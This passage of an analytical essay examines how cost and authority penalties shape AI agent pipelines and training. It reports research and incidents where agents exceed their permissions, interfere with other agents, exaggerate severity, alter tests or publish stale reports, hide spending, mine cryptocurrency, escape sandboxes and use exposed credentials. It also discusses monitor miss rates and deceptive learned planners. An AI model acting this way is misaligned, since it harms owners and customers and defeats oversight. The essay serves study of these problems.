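4. It keeps the higher of the two scores for each kind of authority. The excess is the amount by which the run's highest score goes beyond the envelope.

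A blocked command has no effects, so only the audit before the action can catch it, while the audit afterwards is needed to find any files overwritten by a script that looked harmless.

Suppose a customer of the shop asks where a parcel is. One run looks up the order and asks the courier's system. Another does the same but also searches the payment records of many customers. With invented scores, the comparison looks like this:

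| Kind of authority | What it covers | Envelope | Compliant run | Over-reaching run | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Changing stored data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | Running code put together on the spot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| External | Reaching the edge of the environment or beyond | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Secret | Reading sensitive data | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Scope | Breadth of effects | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
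| Persistence | Changes that outlast the operation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A run's score is a maximum, so a second search at the same level doesn't raise it. Tu and Tu add a penalty for the excess at each step, up to a cap, so repeated overreach draws a somewhat larger penalty than a single instance.

### The reward for two runs

The full reward is

R = 0.60S + 0.20E − 0.20P − 0.05U + 0.10H − 0.75B − 0.05Fᵤ − 0.12Fᵣ

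S is task success, and E is whether the run gathered enough evidence for its answer. P penalises excess authority, and U penalises long runs and loops. H rewards a correct referral to a human. B is the severity of any blocked actions, Fᵤ marks malformed or unsupported actions, and Fᵣ marks forbidden reads.

P combines the weighted excess, an extra penalty for secrets, the capped charge for each step and a term for confidence in the labels. The paper gives no weights for these parts, so suppose P is 0.6 for the over-reaching run. Both runs answer correctly with good evidence, and U is 0.2 for each.

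- The compliant run earns 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.79.
- The over-reaching run also loses 0.12 for excess authority and 0.12 for a forbidden read, which leaves 0.55.
- If the broker had blocked the search at full severity, the run would have lost 0.12 and 0.75 instead and earned −0.08.

An honest run that gathers the evidence but gets the answer wrong earns 0.19, compared with 0.55 for overreach that succeeds. The forbidden search of the payment records subtracts 0.24 and success adds 0.60, so the search raises the expected reward whenever it increases the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points. A blocked search subtracts 0.87, which is more than success and evidence together can add. Success can therefore offset the penalty for overreach that the broker lets through, while the penalty for a severe blocked attempt works almost like a cap.

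These weights keep their size during training because Tu and Tu used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. With the rewards above, if four attempts all succeed and one overreaches, the advantages are +0.06 for each of the three compliant attempts and −0.18 for the other. Under ordinary GRPO, the size of the penalty would make no difference here, because the division would cancel it. Tu and Tu chose the weights by hand and did not test substantially different ones.

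### What the training changed

The model had 4 billion parameters and trained on 1,500 tasks. The main test had 2,896 runs on 500 other tasks, 200 of them from task families absent from the training set. A run counted as a safe success if it completed the task with adequate evidence, the right final state and no reportable excess of authority. Safe success rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and excess-authority events fell from 132 (4.56% of runs) to 23 (0.79%).

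These events are runs that completed the task but overstepped, so the headline gain of 988 safe runs can be split into 879 from completing more tasks and 109 from overstepping less. The model did become more restrained, as the share of completed runs that overstepped fell from 6.6% to 0.8%. But the comparison is with the untrained model, so it cannot show how much of that restraint came from the penalty. Tu and Tu leave experiments to isolate the effect of the authority scores to later work.

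Three training runs with different random seeds produced models that reached 97.63%, 86.29% and 85.98% safe success on a routine set of 206 tasks, compared with 61.65% for the untrained model. Only the best of the three was run on the full test, whose 500 tasks include the 206 used to select it. The two weaker models sometimes sent malformed requests to unfamiliar services. All the tasks were synthetic, and even the unfamiliar task families used the same broker and the same kind of checks as the training tasks.

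Results were much weaker on an outside benchmark that tests whether models choose needlessly powerful tools. The trained model chose them in 45.0% of scenarios and the untrained model in 45.2%.

### Reaching for a stronger tool after an error

That benchmark comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 544 scenarios offers an agent three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task alone. The first call to a narrow tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call works. The powerful tools work the first time. An agent has five turns, and it fails if it uses a powerful tool while a narrow one remains untried.

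Six of the eleven models tested failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest failure rate, 64.9%. Errors had a large effect even on GPT-5.2, a careful model. It chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

Penalizing tool calls would make this worse. The shortest run that uses only narrow tools takes two calls because the first fails, while going directly to a powerful tool takes one.

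General safety training didn't reliably reduce unnecessary use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested two models trained with another method to refuse harmful requests. One model's rate of such use fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, but the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

They then trained three small models specifically to prefer narrow tools, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward was:

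| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task with narrow tools only | 1 |
| Uses a powerful tool after trying all three narrow ones | 0.3 |
| Uses a powerful tool sooner | −1 |
| Anything else, such as trying narrow tools and failing | 0.1 |

Under Tu and Tu's reward, an overreaching success can score higher than an honest failure, but here early use of a powerful tool always scores lower than failing without one, even after a small adjustment for length. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change on tests of general ability. The tools failed in the same way in training and in the test, so the models may have learned mainly to retry after an error. Because a narrow tool was always sufficient, the test can't show whether a trained model would still use a powerful tool when a task required one.

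Tu and Tu later trained their model on 400 more tasks, half of them based on this benchmark. The model's rate fell from 45.0% to 38.1%, and to 26.7% when the prompt also asked for minimal privilege. The reduction seems to carry over mostly to tasks like those in training.

### When no grant is the smallest

Yang's reviewers discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which tools had more privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) found many such cases in real permission systems by analysing the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu counts one grant as smaller than another only if the second allows every operation the first does. There was no single smallest grant for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's tables and about 30% of those built from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services. The tasks came from how the tables group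 operations, so the share in real use could be quite different.

Two Google permissions, for example, allow a program to read the metadata of a BigQuery database project. One opens 286 operations, of which 144 change data. The other opens 565, but only 61 change data. Suppose a tuner charges b for each operation and an extra w for each one that changes data. The two permissions cost the same when

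286b + 144w = 565b + 61w, or w ≈ 3.4b

With a lower w, the tuner ranks the permission that can change more data above the one that reaches more operations, and a higher w reverses that order. The tables don't show which order is right. Xu compared such pairs on four measures of risk, including these two, and found that at least two measures disagreed for 28.7% of the Google pairs.

A coarse scale can give broad and narrow permissions the same rating. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, and gives a 4 both to one that allows access to 355 operations and to one that allows access to 11, although either is enough for the same task. A penalty based on this scale would be the same for both, so it would not favor the narrower permission.

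Xu also asked six recent models to choose from lists of sufficient grants, with no training or search involved. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they chose a grant with no smaller version on the list, so a meter that checks only for unnecessary permissions would have flagged almost none of them. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four measures and better on one.

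### Permitted but not assigned

Even well-chosen permissions usually allow more than the day's work requires, because companies tend to assign permissions by role and work by ticket. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied what agents do with the extra permissions. Two agents running on the same model each prepared a software release on shared servers. Each could cancel the other's jobs, but its written assignment covered only its own. An action counted as a violation if the system permitted it, it fell outside the agent's assignment, and it changed something belonging to the other agent. A program found the violations in the logs without relying on a model's judgement.

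Kanchi varied whether an agent's reward depended on its own result or on its result relative to the other agent's, whether its list of possible actions included the other agent's jobs, and whether the prompt stated what interfering with them would achieve. The models themselves stayed fixed. The number of episodes with a violation, out of 52, was:

| Reward | Other agent's jobs in the list | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
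|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes, with the payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative result | Yes | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative result | Yes, with the payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents held the same permissions in every row, so a penalty on permissions held would have been the same too. A tuner that rewrites prompts and tool menus could move a pipeline from the first row to the last without increasing that penalty. Only a penalty on the authority agents use would differ between the rows. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 episodes of similar tests. All the environments were simulations with two agents.

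In a second simulation, two agents handled security incidents and shared one slot for urgent cases. Without any safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 episodes, and the other agent missed a deadline in 15. A program that refused any action on another agent's incident brought both numbers to zero. A smaller model that judged the actions instead also stopped all the interference. But in one episode, the agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident, took the urgent slot and made the other agent miss its deadline. Because every action it took was on its own incident, a penalty for going out of scope would have been zero. Catching this kind of harm requires measuring side effects.

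### Comparing records before and after a run

Researchers usually count side effects by copying the files and records before a run, comparing them with the state afterwards, and removing the changes that the task required. In a live shop, the comparison would also include changes that customers and staff made during the run. This problem, which also affects starting-state baselines, is why researchers run these tests in closed simulations.

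Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the 286 tasks in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Each task has a contract that states the instruction, what counts as completion and which actions are out of bounds. Programs compared files before and after each run, and a language model judged the rest from the logs. A human checker agreed with its verdict on violations in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

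Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents went out of bounds in 19.2%. More than a third of these violations were on tasks where overstepping did no direct harm to safety or privacy, such as adding an uninvited reaction to the user's own code proposal. A penalty based on such harm would miss them. The software around the model also affected the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in 13.5% of runs in one agent framework and 18.9% in another. A tuner could change that software, though this study did not search over configurations.

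The wording of test tasks can hide side effects altogether. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary requests, such as tidying a folder that contained the only copy of some production passwords. When the prompt listed what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs. Without the list, and with everything else the same, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. A team that writes careful limits into its test tasks could therefore measure no side effects in a pipeline that causes many on real tasks that lack them.

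Snapshots don't record what an agent reads, so Qu and colleagues had to list sensitive locations in advance and watch for access to them. They needed two kinds of log because an agent's built-in file tools bypass the command line. Snapshots can also miss an administrator key that a pipeline creates, uses and deletes within one run.

Disclosure is even harder to measure. In one task from Zhang and colleagues, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posted sensitive code there. A before-and-after comparison shows one new post, but not who copied the code. The comparison can also understate delayed effects. If the shop's pipeline adds a rule that forwards customers' emails to an outside address, the comparison shows one changed setting, although the rule will disclose every later message. No record shows whether a customer has lost trust in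 the shop.

Even a visible violation can go undetected. Both benchmarks look for violations that their designers specified in advance. Tu and Tu cite tests of the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's automatic mode. The classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's own test and up to 81% in an outside test. If a tuner relied on a classifier like this, the penalty weight needed to deter a violation of unknown benefit would have to exceed 1/q, where q is the share of violations detected. That threshold is 1.2 at the lower miss rate and 5.3 at the higher one.

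### Who writes the envelopes?

Every meter of this kind requires someone to decide what each task needs. Tu and Tu's catalogue has 2,000 tasks, each with its own envelope and a written justification. AI coding tools produced most of the tasks under human supervision, and Tu and Tu acknowledge that the judgements in the envelopes may be wrong. At five minutes per ticket, a reviewer at the shop would need about 42 hours for 500 test tickets. The shop could instead write one envelope for each type of ticket, but an envelope that covers every lost-parcel ticket has to allow refunds even when the customer only wants a delivery date.

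Testing could replace some of the judgement. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the permissions requested in the instruction files that coding agents read, which an attacker may have altered. It removes one permission, runs the task again, and marks the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes its tests. For a pipeline with 12 permissions and 500 test tickets, this would take 6,000 extra runs.

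Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the shop's pipeline can find a delivery date in either the order record or the courier's system. Each permission seems unnecessary while the other is present, but the pipeline can't answer if both are removed. The tester could keep each apparently unnecessary permission out while testing the next, but then the order of testing decides which one is kept. Xu found the same problem in the permission tables.

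### Withholding access the task needs

An envelope can also be too small. Tu and Tu's excess formula sets any score below the envelope to zero, so a run that uses too little authority loses reward only if the task fails. A tuner that penalizes permissions held can detect that a permission is needed only if its test tickets include a task that requires it. If one ticket in 200 is a dispute that requires payment records, a random sample of 50 tickets has a 78% chance of containing no such disputes. If it contains none, any penalty on access to the records will lead the tuner to remove that access, just as a penalty on tokens can lead it to remove the policy check.

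Language models do not reliably identify what access a task needs. Tu and Tu report that on AuthBench, which tests this ability, leading models left out necessary access while granting access that the task did not require.

A direct check is to restrict an agent's access and see what stops working. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, which adds limits to an existing test of coding agents. The operating system enforces these limits on network access, files and administrative privileges, each of which can be open, restricted or locked. Comparing restricted and unrestricted runs shows how the limits affect the agent's success and cost. The shop could test its best few configurations this way, using a set of tickets with many rare disputes.

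A pipeline can also ask a person when it lacks access. In tests by Zhang's team, agents that consulted the user before finishing went out of bounds in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though the agents may have chosen to ask on different kinds of tasks. Tu and Tu's reward adds 0.10 for a correct referral. If the shop also rewards referrals, it has to count the clerk's time as a cost, or the tuner may select a pipeline that refers almost every ticket.

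## Do penalties select against pipelines that acquire resources?

Resource acquisition means gaining compute, data, credentials or accounts beyond what the task needs or its owner allowed. If Drexler is right that resource charges remove capacity the task does not use, a charge should remove acquisitions that add nothing to the score. But many acquisitions raise the score, and some also lower the charge.

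Experimental evidence supports the claim that penalties remove useless capacity. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents on 46 Atari games and penalized them for each decision. The standard agent picks an action 12 times a second. The penalized agents could also choose how long to hold an action, up to eight times as long as usual. With the same number of decisions in training, they averaged 3.6 decisions a second and outscored the standard agent in 75% of the games. Their worst result was in Demon Attack, where they scored 30% lower. Some of the gain may come from holding actions longer rather than from the penalty. Still, much of the standard agent's computation evidently added little to its score.

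The agents in these games had nothing to acquire. An agent could not use extra compute now on something that would reduce the compute needed for every later decision.

### When acquisition lowers the bill

Suppose the shop's tuner compares two support pipelines that resolve the same share of tickets. The look-up pipeline searches the customer's records for each ticket and uses 20,000 tokens per ticket. The copying pipeline uses 2 million tokens once to copy the whole customer database and create a standing credential, which it uses to keep the copy up to date. It then uses 12,000 tokens per ticket.

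The copying pipeline saves 8,000 tokens on each ticket, so it recovers its initial 2 million after 250 tickets. Its average use, including the copying, depends on how many tickets it handles:

| Tickets | Look-up pipeline, tokens per ticket | Copying pipeline, tokens per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 | 52,000 |
| 250 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 12,200 |

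Over 1,000 tickets, a penalty of half a point per thousand tokens favours the pipeline that holds everyone's data. That pipeline uses an average of 6,000 fewer tokens per ticket, which gives it a 3-point advantage per ticket. Only a separate scope penalty of more than 3 points per ticket reverses the choice. If the tuner instead applies one penalty for the copy and the credential to the whole run, it has to exceed 3,000 points for 1,000 tickets, or 39,000 points for 10,000 tickets.

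Raising the token penalty makes the problem worse. At one point per thousand tokens, the copying pipeline's lead over 1,000 tickets doubles to 6 points, so the scope penalty must also double to offset it. An owner who raises only the token penalty to limit what the pipeline acquires could end up rewarding it for copying the database.

A token saving also raises the scope charge needed to guarantee deterrence. With perfect detection and no other charges, a penalty larger than the full range of the main metric always deters a violation. Here that range is 100 points, but over 1,000 tickets the copying pipeline also saves 3 points on tokens at the lower weight. The scope charge, which is subtracted from the configuration's average score, would therefore have to exceed 103 points to deter the violation whatever share of tickets each pipeline resolved.

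More generally, if an acquisition uses S tokens and saves s tokens on each task, it has saved as many tokens as it used after S/s tasks. Drexler's argument assumes tasks that are bounded in time and scope, as a single ticket is. But a thousand tickets handled by a pipeline that keeps its files and credentials are closer to one long task. The shop could restore the bound by deleting the copy and revoking the credential after each ticket. The copying pipeline would then need 2,012,000 tokens for every ticket, and almost any penalty on tokens would eliminate it.

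The length of the test also affects which pipeline the tuner keeps. If it tries each candidate on only 50 tickets, it will keep the look-up pipeline, although the copying pipeline would use fewer tokens over a year of real use. This protects the shop only by accident. If the test environment doesn't reset between trials, a later candidate can use a copy made in an earlier trial and need only 12,000 tokens a ticket from the start.

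### Tasks where breaking the rules pays

The database example needs a scope penalty that works. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested one on tasks where exceeding the agent's authority provably earns more than staying within it. The experiments used a single model with 4 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, and did not search over pipeline configurations.

In Shen's API tasks, an agent has a list of jobs to finish before a deadline. It can run them on its own limited computing or send them to an outside service. The instructions limit how many requests it may make, and switching accounts does not renew the allowance, but the service keeps accepting requests after the allowance runs out. The reward is the value of the completed jobs. Extra requests produce real output, so an agent that makes them is not using an exploit. The reward measures the agent's work accurately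 but does not account for whether it had permission to make those requests.

Shen ran two reference solutions through the agent's own tools before accepting a task:

1. The first stays within the rules and meets the minimum goal, so the task never forces a violation.
2. The second breaks a rule and earns more than U, a computed upper limit on what any compliant strategy can earn.

An attempt counts as a profitable violation only if it breaks a rule and its reward exceeds what compliance could have earned. An agent that makes too many requests and still works badly breaks a rule without profiting from it. A language model turned each set of rules into a realistic work order with its own documents and tools, at a cost of about two cents per task.

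One version of the training rewarded only output. The other also subtracted 1 from the reward of any attempt that contained a violation, whatever happened afterwards. In two cases that Shen describes, attempts with a violation scored 0.04 and 0.053 above the limit for compliant attempts, so a penalty of 1 was large enough to make compliance the better choice.

The test used 24 new API tasks, with two attempts at each. Every task came in two versions that differed only in the size of the allowance:

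| API tasks | Untrained | Trained on output alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, small allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Violations of any kind, small allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Goal met without a violation, small allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work, small allowance | .675 | .908 | .689 |
| Real work, large allowance | .834 | .999 | .965 |

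Training on output alone raised both real work and violations. The penalty removed the violations that had made extra work possible, along with most of that extra work. Under the small allowance, the penalised model did barely more work than the untrained one. Under the large allowance, its work was .965, compared with .834 for the untrained model, so training had made it better at the jobs. It had also learned to adjust its requests to the allowance, making 9 on one set of jobs when the allowance was small and 17 when it was large.

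Four of the penalised model's 48 attempts under the small allowance still broke a rule. None of the four earned more than the best compliant strategy, though the model may have earned more by breaking the rule than it would have by complying. With only 48 attempts, the true rate of profitable violations could still be several per cent. In a larger test on the same kind of task, with varied allowances and wording, the penalised model committed one profitable violation in 288 attempts, compared with 10 for the untrained model and 135 for the model trained on output alone.

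The penalty is the same for one unauthorised request as for a hundred, so an attempt that has already exceeded the allowance incurs no extra penalty for making more requests. Similarly, once an agent under an unreachability penalty has broken one vase, it can break more without further penalty.

This experiment is good evidence for a penalty on unauthorised use. It is no evidence for a penalty on tokens, because the reward had no term for tokens or computing time, and requests within the allowance were not penalised.

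### A minority of tasks is enough

Most ordinary tasks probably offer no reward for breaking the rules, so a developer might hope that training on a realistic mixture would not teach rule-breaking. Shen tested this by varying the share of tasks that rewarded violations and giving the other tasks allowances large enough to make violations unnecessary.

After equal amounts of training, profitable violations on the API tasks were much rarer when a quarter of the training tasks rewarded them (18.8%) than when all of them did (81.3%). This difference disappeared with further training. After 128 updates, the model trained on the 25% mixture committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts on the API tasks and 83.3% on a second family of tasks, which involve spending a budget over several periods. That training run used 256 different tasks, so about 64 tasks that rewarded violations were enough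 to produce these rates.

The same model did perfect work on API tasks with the large allowance, so a team that tested it only on those tasks would have seen steady improvement and no violations. A tuner searching over configurations faces a similar risk if its example tickets never record whether the pipeline had permission, because extra access that helps on a quarter of tickets and does no harm on the rest raises the average score.

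### Higher scores for less work

In Shen's reporting tasks, breaking the rules lets the agent do less of the real work. The agent has to repair software and publish evidence that the software passes its tests. The reward is based on the published report, and the tools let the agent change the tests or submit a report from before its latest edits.

Training on the reported score raised profitable violations from 1 of 48 attempts to all 48. The score approached its maximum while repairs fell. Even with wider permissions, the share of real work fell from .926 to .208. In one attempt, a model trained on other tasks published an out-of-date report and scored 1.000 with about a fifth of the repairs done, although no compliant strategy could have scored more than .947.

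The model trained with the penalty committed no violations in 48 restricted attempts and scored .808 on real work. Under the wider permissions, it scored .813, compared with .208 for the model trained without a penalty and .926 for the untrained model. So the penalty prevented most of the damage, though this round of training made the model somewhat worse at repairs.

An independent inspection of the repaired software would expose the false reports. The same kind of inspection would show nothing wrong with the API jobs, because the work is real, so somebody has to count the requests to catch those violations.

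### Does the restraint carry over?

Shen also tested the models under rules that they had not met in training. The figures are for violations of any kind:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on output alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| API tasks with a separate limit for each account | 34.4% | 81.3% | 15.6% |
| Releasing a product while the evidence rules change | 32.8% | 46.9% | 10.9% |
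| The same, with a supplier's permissions also changing | 57.8% | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Trained on reporting tasks, tested on budgets | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |

Restraint carried over well to separate account limits, which resemble the rule in training. It also carried over to the first set of release tasks, where the owner changes a validation rule after the agent has obtained a passing report. The agent has to test again before it publishes, even though the product is unchanged. All three models completed the work, so they differed only in whether they followed the rules.

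The results were weaker when several requirements changed at once. The penalised model still broke a rule in 43.8% of attempts, and it committed profitable violations in 17 out of 64, compared with 20 for the model trained without a penalty. After training on reporting tasks, the penalised model broke the budget rules as often as the untrained one, although its rate of profitable violations was a little lower (27.4% compared with 32.3%). In that test, the penalty stopped training from making behaviour worse but did not reduce the overall violation rate below its starting point.

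Shortcuts can also carry over. A model trained without the penalty on budgets and API requests later used forbidden test answers in two data-science submissions that Shen examined. Shen did not estimate how often this happened.

### Habits already learned

A penalty worked much less well when it was added late. Shen took a model that had already learned to break the rules and continued training it with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, the model had violations of some kind in 44 of 48 API attempts, compared with 34 with it. The model penalised from the beginning had violations in only 4 of 48 attempts, although that test used a different number of tasks and attempts per task. On the budget tasks, the late penalty reduced violations from 43 to 31.

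The training method may explain part of this. If every attempt in a GRPO group contains a violation, the penalty lowers all their rewards equally, so training still favours whichever violation earned the most. If a model breaks the rules in nine attempts out of ten, about 43% of its groups of eight will contain no compliant attempt. At the untrained model's rate of 27%, almost none would. Shen did not test this explanation, but if it is right, adding a compliant example to each group might help. Ye's team similarly added known successful runs so that their models would not stop using tools.

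A search over configurations can have the same problem. If every pipeline in the tuner's population holds the standing credential, a fixed penalty for holding it lowers all their scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the tuner can restore an earlier configuration, or try removing the credential, more easily than a developer can remove a learned behavior from a model's parameters.

### A check that missed nothing

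The penalty relied on a more accurate check than the shop could expect to have. Shen wrote the rules into the program that ran each task, which recorded every request and edit. The agent could not alter the program or its records. The check therefore caught every violation, including those the agent later corrected, and raised no false alarms.

A check that missed some violations would weaken the penalty. On the API tasks, the model trained on output alone did about 0.22 more restricted work than the penalised one. If a violation was worth roughly that much, a penalty of 1 would outweigh the gain only if the check caught more than 22% of violations. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode missed up to 81% of overeager actions in one test. At that rate it would catch only 19%, which is slightly too few.

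That calculation assumes that violations escape detection at random. If a check counts requests to the outside service but not, say, the use of a colleague's account, using the account incurs no penalty. Training would then tend to replace the requests with use of the account, and a larger penalty would only strengthen the incentive to switch.

In Shen's environments, it was also always possible for the agent to meet the goal without breaking a rule. A real ticket may be impossible to resolve within the pipeline's permissions, and then the penalty has to make failing or asking for help score better than taking extra access.

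### Acquisition during training

Models have also acquired resources during training that nobody designed to elicit this behavior. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report by a team linked to Alibaba on an agent model called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers during reinforcement learning. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the model's tool calls had caused the traffic.

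The model had probed internal network resources and opened a connection that could give an outside machine access to a training server. It had also used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Its task instructions did not request any of this, and the tasks did not require it. The team attributed the behaviour to side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning, but did not establish why the model had mined cryptocurrency in particular. In response, they built training examples of safe behaviour in similar situations.

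The report's account of the incident mentions no penalty for compute or network use, and the reinforcement learning tasks had outcomes that tests could check. A penalty on processor time might have discouraged the mining. Mining contributed nothing to the tasks, so it is the kind of waste Drexler's argument covers, provided the meter attributes the processor time to the right attempt. A penalty on tokens would have counted the short commands that started the mining but not the computing that followed.

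Training can reward an agent for gaining access outside the scope of its task, as OpenAI reported in August 2026. Its technical report examined why agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Earlier, in training, one agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, found a way to gain administrator rights and changed the time directly. Another agent, which had to recreate a hidden program, gained access to the original and copied it. Both attempts received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the incident.

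OpenAI's discussion of these rewards mentions no penalty for using tokens, compute or access. A modest token penalty would probably not have outweighed them, since the timestamp task gave a reward for success that honest work could not have earned.

Some of OpenAI's evidence favours limiting tokens. In the evaluation, agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their surroundings and join an unauthorised message board. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A token penalty makes stopping early the best response to an impossible task, which leaves the agent less time to probe its surroundings. However, the agent may also stop early on tasks that are difficult but possible.

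OpenAI disclosed another case in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, an agent in training got online from an environment meant to have no internet access and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training with tool use on its most capable models. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* says the agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post. OpenAI also found agents that had used exposed passwords to enter online services, and notified dozens of organisations about these and other cases.

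Neither news account mentions a cost penalty. If there had been a penalty on tokens, using the chatbot could even have reduced it, because the agent could hand over some of the work. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, but the run continued for more than two hours. So even a violation that the monitoring system detects can do harm before anyone applies the penalty.

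In *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, Ofonagoro (2026) describes another case, in which a research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and omitted the spending from its report. A penalty based on agents' own reports would not have counted that spending.

These incidents show that models can acquire resources without being told to, and that some training rewards encourage it. None of them included a comparison of training with and without a penalty, so they cannot show how much a penalty would have helped.

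### Would charging for computation discourage planning?

In an older theoretical paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues (2019) considered models that learn during training to plan internally. Such a model, which they called a mesa-optimiser, searches through possible actions for those that best serve its own objective, which may differ from the one used in training. Resource acquisition is a particular concern because compute, money and access help with many objectives.

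Planning takes computation every time the model runs. A planner with five options at each of six steps has 5⁶, or 15,625, sequences to compare. Training could instead do this work in advance and store rules for what to do in each situation. A penalty on running time therefore favours stored rules over planning, and might make learned planners less likely.

But planning may add more to the score than the penalty subtracts, and tuning would then keep it. Stored rules work well when the same situations keep coming up, whereas a planner can handle situations that nobody prepared for. Planning would therefore survive on varied and difficult tasks, where its plans could also do the most harm.

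Hubinger and his coauthors argued that a penalty on running time also favours planners with objectives that are quick to evaluate, and these objectives may be poor substitutes for the intended one. Evolution, for example, gave babies an aversion to pain, which they follow without calculating how an injury would affect their number of descendants. This aversion takes little computation and usually works, but people can also pursue comfort in ways that do nothing for reproduction. A penalty on computation could therefore make planners rarer while making the remaining ones more likely to have the wrong goal.

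In the limiting case, a size penalty would select the smallest circuit (a fixed network of simple logical operations) that performs a task. In a 2018 essay, *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Paul Christiano asked whether such a circuit could contain a harmful planner. Suppose the planner does the task well only because good performance serves its hidden aim. It has to work out both how to do the task and why doing so serves that aim. If the second calculation could be removed, a smaller circuit would do the same task, so the original could not have been the smallest.

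The argument is weakest in assuming that the two calculations are separate, because the hidden aim might be part of the most compact way to work out what to do. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that, under certain assumptions, there are tasks for which the smallest circuit is deceptive. Even if the smallest circuit were always safe, ordinary training would not necessarily find it. A penalty only favors smaller or faster solutions among those that training reaches.

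The agents trained by Orenstein and colleagues provide little evidence on this question. They had no model of the game to plan with, and they incurred a penalty for each decision regardless of how much calculation it took. Such a penalty could make foresight more valuable, because holding an action for longer commits an agent further into the future.

Token penalties are also a poor measure of internal planning. A language model does a similar amount of calculation for each token, whatever it is working out, so the penalty falls on planning written out over many tokens but not on planning that fits inside the calculation for one. If a model could do the same planning without writing it down, a token penalty would reward it for doing so. The planning would then be harder to detect, because OpenAI identified much of the cheating in its training runs by reading the models' written reasoning.

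## Do penalties push the search toward cheap exploits of the main metric?

A token penalty can make a stock reply outscore genuine support pipelines, and lowering the penalty may only bring back the waste it was meant to remove. Suppose three support pipelines remain at the end of the shop's search. The careful pipeline scores 0.80 on the main metric and costs 10 cents a ticket. The sprawling one reads more records and calls larger models, scoring 0.86 at 40 cents. The third sends every customer the same stock reply. It scores 0.78 at 2 cents but solves only 30% of customers' problems, so its true quality is 0.30.

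Let λ be the score that one cent costs. The careful pipeline beats the sprawling one when

0.80 − 10λ > 0.86 − 40λ, so λ > 0.0020

and it beats the exploit when

0.80 − 10λ > 0.78 − 2λ, so λ < 0.0025

The tuner therefore picks the careful pipeline only at weights between 0.0020 and 0.0025:

| Weight λ | Careful | Sprawling | Exploit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.780 | Sprawling |
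| 0.0010 | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.778 | Sprawling |
| 0.00225 | 0.7775 | 0.770 | 0.7755 | Careful |
| 0.0030 | 0.770 | 0.740 | 0.774 | Exploit |
| 0.0100 | 0.700 | 0.460 | 0.760 | Exploit |

An owner who raises the weight in steps could easily skip that range. The cost would fall from 40 cents to 2 and the score by only 0.08, which would look like a good trade to anyone who saw only those two numbers.

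The owner also can't choose a weight in this range in advance, because calculating the range requires knowing which candidate is the exploit. The range disappears if the exploit scores 0.784 instead of 0.78, and one more accepted reply on a 50-ticket test adds 0.02. If the exploit scored 0.82, it would beat the careful pipeline on both score and cost, so the search wouldn't select the careful pipeline at any weight. It would select the sprawling pipeline at weights below about 0.001 and the exploit at weights above that.

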